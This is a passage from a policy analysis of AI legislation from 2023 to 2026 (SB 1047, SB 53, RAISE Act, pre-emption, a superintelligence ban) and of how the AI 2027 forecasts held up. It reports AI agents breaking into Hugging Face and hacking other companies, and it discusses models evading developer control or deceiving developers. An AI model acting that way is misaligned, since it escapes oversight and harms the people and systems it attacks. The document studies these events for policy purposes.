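The timing fits less well. The break-in happened in July and METR published its findings in August, but Solender dated the frenzy in Congress to Coxon's post in September and did not mention Hugging Face. If the incident had been enough by itself, members should have reacted sooner. The summer recess may explain part of the delay, but members were already asking about human destruction in April, three months before the attack, which the recess cannot explain.

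The break-in may instead have made people more willing to believe a warning, as it may have in the Engagious focus groups. But Coxon also had public support from senior colleagues, unlike people who had resigned earlier. The break-in and that support came within about two months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at September alone.

The proposals themselves offer a better clue. A lawmaker focused mainly on the break-in would probably want rules on how companies isolate AI systems during tests, or on how quickly they must report an escape. The proposals Solender described in the first three days were a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a special committee. The kill switch could be a response to either the attack or the warnings. The ban goes well beyond the attack, which existing models carried out, and is much closer to what Coxon and the scenarios warned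 about. Kokotajlo's request for proper investigations follows most directly from what happened at Hugging Face.

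## Which near-term measures passed, stalled or failed

If talk of superintelligence takes time away from other subjects, the effect should be visible in which bills pass, because passing a law takes months of drafting, bargaining and voting. Speeches are a weaker test, since a member of Congress can mention extinction, layoffs and chatbots in the same five minutes.

The distraction hypothesis predicts that bills on present harms will stall when public argument about AI futures is loudest. In the US, it was loudest after the pause letter and the extinction statement in spring 2023, during a fight over a California safety bill in summer 2024, and from September 2026. If warnings about catastrophic risk help regulation, legislatures should have passed laws based on those warnings. Critics who think scenarios lead to the wrong rules should expect those laws to ban AI development or restrict it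 to a few licensed companies. More than one of these predictions can be right, since a state can pass a chatbot law and a safety law in the same month.

The table lists the main measures by date. Its last column shows whether people argued from what AI might do in future or only from harm it had already done.

| Measure | Harm or aim | Position in December 2026 | Arguments from future risk |
|---|---|---|---|
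| EU AI Act (August 2024) | Unsafe or biased AI in areas such as hiring; severe risks from the most capable models | Partly in force; the EU is delaying other parts | Mainly for the rules on the most capable models |
| AB 2930, California (2024) | Discrimination by automated systems | Its author shelved it in August 2024 | Rare |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Catastrophes involving the largest models | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | From supporters |
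| Take It Down Act, US (May 2025) | Intimate images, including deepfakes | Law | Rare |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, US (2025) | Blocking state rules | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | From both sides |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | Catastrophes, including loss of control | Law | From supporters and in the law's own text |
| SB 243, California (October 2025) | Harm to users of companion chatbots | Law | Rare |
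| Trump's order on state AI laws (December 2025) | Challenging state rules | In force, but opponents contest it | From supporters, about losing a race |
| RAISE Act, New York (December 2025) | Catastrophes involving the largest models | Law, with duties from January 2027 | From supporters |
| Great American AI Act, US (June 2026) | Audits of leading companies; a three-year freeze on some state laws | Draft | From supporters and from critics who wanted more |
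| House child-safety bills, US (June 2026) | Harm to children online | Passed the House only | Rare |
| California's laws on children, workers and deepfakes (September 2026) | Present harms | Signed | Rare |
| California's law on independent verifiers (September 2026) | Safety risks from AI models | Signed; the state is writing the criteria | From supporters, along with recent incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US (September 2026) | Extinction and loss of control | Bill | From supporters |

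### Laws on present harms

California is a good place to check whether debate about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, because its legislature has worked on both every year since 2024. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the most disputed AI bill in the country. He had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days, as he noted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The state enacted more than a dozen AI laws the following year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

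On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. They include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Real cases prompted some of the bills, and Jocelyn Wiener remarked in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) that even ten years earlier those cases would have seemed like fiction.

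More laws followed on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists laws on deepfakes, watermarks and bias in medical software, and several on work. Employers may no longer rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss someone, they must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and they may not use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. These laws partly help the Amazon warehouse worker James O'Sullivan described, since her employer can't rely on software alone to dismiss her, but it could apparently still use a handheld device to time her breaks.

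Newsom had vetoed a similar bill on automated dismissals, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. That protection therefore failed in a fairly quiet year and passed when alarm about extinction was near its height, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. California's legislators voted on these bills after the July break-in at Hugging Face and finished by 31 August, before Coxon's warning, so only the governor still had to consider the bills in September.

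In California, AB 2930 would have made companies test automated systems for discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The bill and a successor both failed, more likely because of opposition than because of competition from SB 1047. AB 2930 is still the state's best case for distraction, since bias audits are one of the measures O'Sullivan wants and nearly everyone was watching SB 1047 at the time. Its author shelved it at the end of August 2024, days after SB 1047 had passed. But business groups had fought AB 2930 for months, and amendments had already limited it to employment. The successor stalled in September 2025, when there was no comparable panic.

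President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, about six weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Broader child-safety rules have been harder for Congress to pass. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that the House passed a set of bills in late June 2026 that conflicted with what Senator Marsha Blackburn and a bipartisan group of senators wanted. Blackburn had hoped to combine different child-safety rules with a narrow limit on state AI laws, but her talks with the White House appeared to have stalled by mid-July. The bills ran into trouble because the two chambers disagreed, and nobody in the account blamed the debate about superintelligence. A senior aide described the House Democrats' AI agenda that month as "jobs,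 energy and child safety".

The European Union's AI Act seems to fit the distraction hypothesis better, because the rules closest to present harms are the ones being delayed, but the reasons offered for the delay have little to do with extinction. The act's rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for those that pose severe risks, began in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, October 2026) noted that the EU was delaying parts of the act. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and European firms had lobbied for more time because they feared falling behind.

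### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener wrote to prevent disasters that had not happened yet. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," Wiener told a reporter, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported him. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation.

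Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

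About two weeks after the veto, *Time* magazine published a proposal by two people on opposite sides of that fight. Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, had argued against SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had supported it. They disagreed about how AI would develop, but they agreed on four kinds of transparency:

- Companies should disclose important new capabilities while a model is still in development.
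- They should publish the goals and principles they try to train into their models.
- They should publish their arguments that a model is safe, so that outside experts can criticise them.
- Whistleblowers should have legal protection.

These measures are useful whether or not superintelligence is close. The same is true of the measures that the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on about a year later.

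Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, stressed transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the report "perhaps gave the green light" for Wiener to add both to a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is openly based on concern about future danger. Legislators wrote that without care, advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They defined a catastrophic risk as a risk that AI will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's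 control.

SB 53 only partly meets the four proposals. It protects whistleblowers. Large companies must publish a safety plan and summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to argue that a model is safe. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This partly addresses the worry in *AI 2027* that outsiders will be months behind, but the summaries are confidential, so the public won't see them. The law does not require companies to publish the values they train into a model. Nothing suggests that Wiener took his text from the *Time* article. The legislature credited Newsom's experts, and companies were already publishing some of the required information voluntarily.

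The new law still applies only to the largest models. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised this same focus in 2024. The 2025 law imposes lighter duties than the 2024 bill, as shown in the comparison below, which also includes New York's RAISE Act.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
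|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes, every year | No, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors | No |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

New York's legislature passed a tougher RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace it with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it in December after a compromise, and the agreed amendments followed on 27 March 2026. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act's focus on catastrophic risk with most state AI laws, which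 deal with bias, discrimination or consumer issues. New York also addressed those subjects in the same year, enacting rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media, MultiState notes.

Two large states have passed laws because of what AI might do, as defenders of the warnings would predict. Neither law limits who may build AI, so the critics' fear of licences and monopolies has not come true there. The laws may be too weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53.

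### What the break-in revealed about SB 53

In July 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law's drafters had worried about this kind of event, but their definitions fit it badly. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers could dispute at length. A lower threshold written for ordinary hacking would have worked better here than one written for disasters.

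Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), signed on 18 September. He asked officials how to widen the definition to cover the recent incidents. He also asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside AI companies' labs and on a "kill switch" for the most capable models. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as a change of tune because SB 1047 had contained a shutdown requirement. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed a law creating a system to certify independent organisations that review AI models. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria.

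The order cites agents that hacked other companies and attempts to make bioweapons, but no scenario or forecast. Newsom had asked for evidence in 2024, and by his account he acted in 2026 because he now had it. But people who feared future disasters had already drafted a remedy and argued over it for months, so officials did not have to invent one. Scott Alexander defended *AI 2040* with a similar idea from Milton Friedman, that a plan can fail at first and still be useful in a crisis.

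The measure may fail again. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Eight days later he said he was "ready to go" on new laws but needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). By then he had less than six weeks left in office.

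### The fight over pre-emption

State laws matter so much in the US because Congress has passed few AI laws. But Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a national law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that a patchwork of rules would help China win the AI race. Blackburn and others feared the moratorium would block state laws that protected children and musicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the moratorium, objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

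Uncertainty about the future helped protect ordinary state laws in this case, although most opponents had more immediate reasons. Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a similar argument in Congress the previous week, but the vote was too lopsided to tell how much any single argument mattered.

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried another route, an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The dispute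 was still going on in late November 2026.

A draft bill from June 2026 shows most clearly how concern about powerful AI could weaken rules on present harms. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed auditing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In exchange, their 269-page Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A legislator worried about loss of control might accept that bargain, and people in a state with a useful law would lose protection. How much they would lose depends on what counts as "development", which clearly includes how companies test their models but might not include how employers use them.

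The distraction hypothesis usually concerns attention, but both sides can make a trade like this knowing exactly what they are giving up. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group worried about catastrophe was also dissatisfied, saying the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

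### The superintelligence ban and smaller bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than the usual definition, and many people would call such a system AGI.

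The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models could automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Critics of scenarios expected this kind of law, and its sponsors explicitly justify it as necessary for the survival of humanity.

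Sanders's superintelligence bill has had little chance to take floor time from other bills. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The House had almost no time left before the elections, and well before Coxon's warning many Democrats had already decided to wait. In July a senior Democratic aide asked Guggenheim why the party should negotiate with itself before it knew who would control the next Congress.

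The ban could still compete with near-term measures for support. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives called it a top priority for Congress and for Democrats who might run for president. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors' fears, praised them but would not endorse the ban. He wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If a group like his has to choose between campaigns, working on the ban would leave it less time for incident reporting.

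The reverse could also happen, because a reporting requirement looks moderate next to a bill that threatens executives with prison. A company that fears such a bill may stop fighting the reporting requirement. Casar himself soon proposed something smaller, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in an interview released on 11 November. He thought some Republicans might support it.

A short bill might be no easier to enforce. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. As with a limit on research computing, a regulator would have to measure automated research inside the companies. A transparency law, one of the modest measures the narrower ban might compete with, could provide the data the regulator would need.

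Ro Khanna's approach is riskier for ordinary rules. In late September he announced a comprehensive AI bill that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A member of Congress who likes everything except the ban would have to reject the whole bill or get it changed. Separate bills avoid this, but each needs its own hearing and vote. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their committees will have to decide which bills to take up first. Until then, the claim that the ban crowds out smaller bills is mostly a prediction.

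### Enforcement of existing law

Agencies and courts have acted on present harms throughout this period. In December 2023, the same year as the extinction statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy its chatbot had invented. Chisholm uses that case to argue that judges can adapt old law to AI one dispute at a time. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots.

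The FTC then applied the same general powers to the dangers that scenarios describe. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards as well as privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency is relying on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which long predates concern about rogue AI. Only weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had asked the Senate for better access to information about incidents, and an investigator with subpoena power can get some of that information without a new law. But a subpoena covers only one inquiry, and the FTC does not have to publish what it learns.

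California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit is a serious test of Lina Khan's argument that existing laws already cover AI companies, and the courts have not yet ruled. California did not need a kill-switch law to sue, but it filed four months after the attack, which would be far too slow in the kind of crisis that *AI 2027* describes.

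### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Summits produce fewer binding rules than legislatures, but their agendas show what governments choose to discuss. Most of the sessions on risk at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 covered subjects connected with extinction. Before the summit began, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and other organisations signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity" and complaining that the government had shut out the people AI affected most. They argued that, for many of those people, the urgent danger was being sacked or wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

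The protest was accurate about the guest list and the agenda, but it is harder to say what the organisations lost. The Bletchley summit led to a declaration, a series of scientific reviews and cooperation on testing, but no binding rules, even on extinction. The February 2025 summit in Paris offers a rough comparison, because its organisers gave much more room to jobs, inclusion and the environment. It also ended with a non-binding declaration, which the US and Britain refused to sign. Moving extinction down the agenda was not enough to produce rules on unfair dismissal. Trump's return to office is one obvious reason, so the comparison doesn't show that Bletchley's focus on extinction did no harm.

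On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed another international agreement, the Manchester Compact, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and plans to pursue the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A single country could adopt most of these measures immediately, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

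This is one of the clearest examples of a near-term measure being put off while a project about AI's future takes priority. But governments had already been postponing a British AI bill since 2024, partly because they did not want to diverge from Washington. If the compact fails, ministers will have spent another year without a domestic law, though success would at least give Parliament agreed principles to put into one.

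### Lobbying, elections and incidents

Most of these outcomes have explanations that don't involve beliefs about superintelligence, and industry lobbying is the most consistent one. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the RAISE Act became weaker after pressure from technology companies, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's first offer as a complete rewrite. Business groups also fought SB 1047 and the California bill on discrimination. If companies weaken laws on both catastrophes and bias, a stalled bias bill is poor evidence that debate about superintelligence distracted anyone.

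Changes of government have ended both kinds of rule too. When Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended both its civil rights provisions and its reporting duties for large models. The FTC under Khan ordered a company called Rytr to stop selling an AI tool that wrote fake reviews, but in December 2025, under Andrew Ferguson, it set that order aside as a burden on innovation. The reversal followed a change in the agency's leadership, with no change in the warnings about extinction.

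Incidents may account for much of what passed. Parents whose children had been harmed helped bring about the chatbot laws, and the hacks prompted Newsom's order. Personal ambition probably mattered too. Kuang calls Newsom a likely 2028 presidential candidate, and Cappelletti saw several possible candidates rushing out AI proposals that September. When a governor cites a hack, a bioweapon and the future of humanity in one speech, any of these, or polling, may have been the reason for acting.

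Nobody can yet judge whether the laws based on catastrophic risk work. Companies' incident reports under California's SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. The number of laws passed is also a poor measure of their strength. California's 13 bills on children and technology might together achieve less than one well-enforced rule on bias. Legislative records also omit bills that nobody drafted, so a committee that neglected hiring software because its staff spent the spring on kill switches would have the same record as one that had no interest in the subject.

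## Missed dates and the credibility of detailed forecasts

California's SB 53 covers a developer once it has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, so the law would work the same way whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040. A missed date could still hurt laws like this one. A legislator who hears that *AI 2027* got its year wrong may stop listening to its authors, and to other people who warn about AI, even when they ask for something modest. Judging whether that has happened requires knowing what *AI 2027* forecast, how wrong it was and how officials reacted.

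### Which dates moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that its critics often treat as one. Three of them matter most:

- Coding is automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- AI research is automated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- AGI, as the group uses the word, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is stricter than the usual meaning and close to superintelligence.

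The title *AI 2027* gave the authors' most likely year for AGI, and a footnote on the original front page mentioned that their medians were later. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Daniel Kokotajlo explained that his median had moved to 2028 before the story's publication, but too late to rewrite it.

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought each milestone had an even chance of arriving. The last row gives the whole team's view in a different form.

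| Date of forecast | Automated coding | Automated AI research | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland: 2030 | — | Kokotajlo: 2028; Lifland: 2031 |
| November 2025 | — | — | Kokotajlo: 2030; Lifland: 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | — | Kokotajlo: December 2030; Lifland: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | — | Both about 18 months earlier than in January |
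| September 2026 | — | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 | — |
| November 2026 | — | Probably during 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The AI 2027 timeline estimates moved later during 2025, partly because AI progress was slower than in the scenario and partly because the authors had made mistakes. They paid an outside critic, who writes as titotal, $500 for finding some of these mistakes. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the main correction would have moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

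In early 2026 the estimates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than its authors expected. The evaluator METR measures the length of the programming tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, instead of the five and a half he had previously assumed.

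The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

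That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3x and 3x, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The new forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Swings this large make the forecasts hard to use as deadlines. In January, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, but ten months later his team thought AGI before 2028 was about as likely as not. The model behind many of these numbers is also sensitive to its parameters. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing one of that model's 33 parameters could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

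### Marcus, Krishnan and the newspapers

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction when it came out. After Kokotajlo's estimate slipped to around 2030, Marcus complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". He argued that the scenario had shaped the White House's thinking and helped AI companies raise money by making AGI seem close, and that the government now had to rethink its policy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled.

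Marcus did not say which policies should change. The administration's AI policy at the time was mainly to build quickly, stay ahead of China and stop states from regulating. If officials had adopted that policy because they thought AGI was about to arrive, a later estimate for its arrival should have made them less hurried and more willing to let states act. But President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, after the estimate had slipped. Krishnan's annoyance may have damaged the authors' standing with him, but it did not visibly change the policy.

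Marcus also treated the new estimate as proof that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But a median of 2030 leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival, including some chance before 2029. He gave no probability for his own prediction, and nobody can score it until the term is over.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline for AI possibly destroying humanity. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some AI 2027 authors expected AGI later. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some articles made the authors sound confident about 2027. Other articles compared the most likely year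 from the old forecast with a median-type estimate from the new one, which exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years since April 2025, but a reader who counts from the year in AI 2027's title gets about three and a half.

The authors conceded that this mistake was easy to make, because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They wrote to each publication, but only one answered, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

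The reply shows that the press overstated the slip, but the slip was real, and the authors had chosen the title. A story needs dates, as Kokotajlo's team argues, but the authors could have left the date out of the title, which many more people will see than the first footnote.

### How the predictions turned out

The AI 2027 team has published two sets of scores for its own predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted speed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI would automate coding by mid-2027, only a few months later than in the scenario.

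| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| A lead of three to nine months over rivals in late 2025 | No more than about two months |
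| AI speeds up coding in early 2026 | The authors judge this part very accurate |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | The authors doubt that any company can |
| AI becomes much more important to the public | The survey the authors had chosen showed no rise |

The prediction in the last row was the team's biggest error, though they suspect they chose the wrong survey. It is also the prediction most relevant to regulation. If the public had come to care about AI as quickly as in the story, campaigners could have put much more pressure on Congress. The Argument's poll found that few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in early summer 2026.

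The two overall scores are not directly comparable, because the authors dropped some older predictions before the August scoring, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Their prediction for the coding test in the table was one of their worst misses. Part of the improvement may therefore come from scoring a different set of predictions.

The newsletter Second Thoughts also objected to the February figure, arguing that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%, while AI's contribution to speeding up research was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. The authors replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to research had also exceeded the forecast by the autumn.

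*Checking in on AI-2027*, from September 2025, was more favorable. It found that reality was about a month behind the story, but acknowledged that the story's early predictions were the easiest to verify. Many of them described products that companies were already developing.

Kokotajlo's longer record shows a similar pattern. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed them by subject and found that the technical predictions mostly held up, such as the one that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, but that most of those about politics, international relations and culture did not. The China and public-opinion rows in the table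 suggest that *AI 2027* has the same weakness. A legislator could reasonably take its account of the technology more seriously than its account of what governments will do.

Forecasts of AI progress are also more often too late than too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. If a government had ignored every forecaster who had once been too early, most of its remaining advisers would have been people who underestimated progress.

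### Ten likely steps and one unlikely story

A detailed scenario would rarely come true as written, even if its author were perfectly calibrated, because every step has to happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

The steps in a scenario are rarely independent. For example, a company that has automated coding is more likely to automate research. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen can be anywhere from zero, if exactly one step, not always the same one, fails every time, to 90%, if the steps always succeed or fail together. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities.

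Lifland accepts that most of the details in *AI 2027* were unlikely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that the team tried to choose the most likely version of the main developments and then had to fill in specifics, such as exactly which goals the AI would acquire. He thought they had given their choice of goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

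Professional forecasters also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, one group of forecasters estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher probability, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

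Kahneman and Tversky also described a simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. In a related experiment before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then rated the result they had imagined as more likely. A vivid scenario could affect a senator in the same way, and the AI Futures Project warns that it can also affect the people who write it. But these experiments used short descriptions or brief exercises, so we can't tell from them how much a long scenario with footnotes would mislead anyone.

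### Why a law may not need the whole story

The arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that events will follow *AI 2027*, but a much weaker reason to reject a law. Most near-term measures would be useful even if only part of the scenario came true. An incident-reporting law becomes useful when an AI system causes serious harm, even if China never steals a model and nobody automates AI research. If the need for the law depends on two steps with an 80% chance each, there is a 64% chance that it will be needed (0.8 × 0.8), compared with an 11% chance that the whole ten-step story happens.

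Several paths can also lead to the same danger. The particular goals that Lifland's team chose for the AI were improbable, but an AI with some other unintended goal might also deceive its developers. If four mutually exclusive scenarios each had an 11% chance and all ended with people losing control, the chance of that ending would be 44%.

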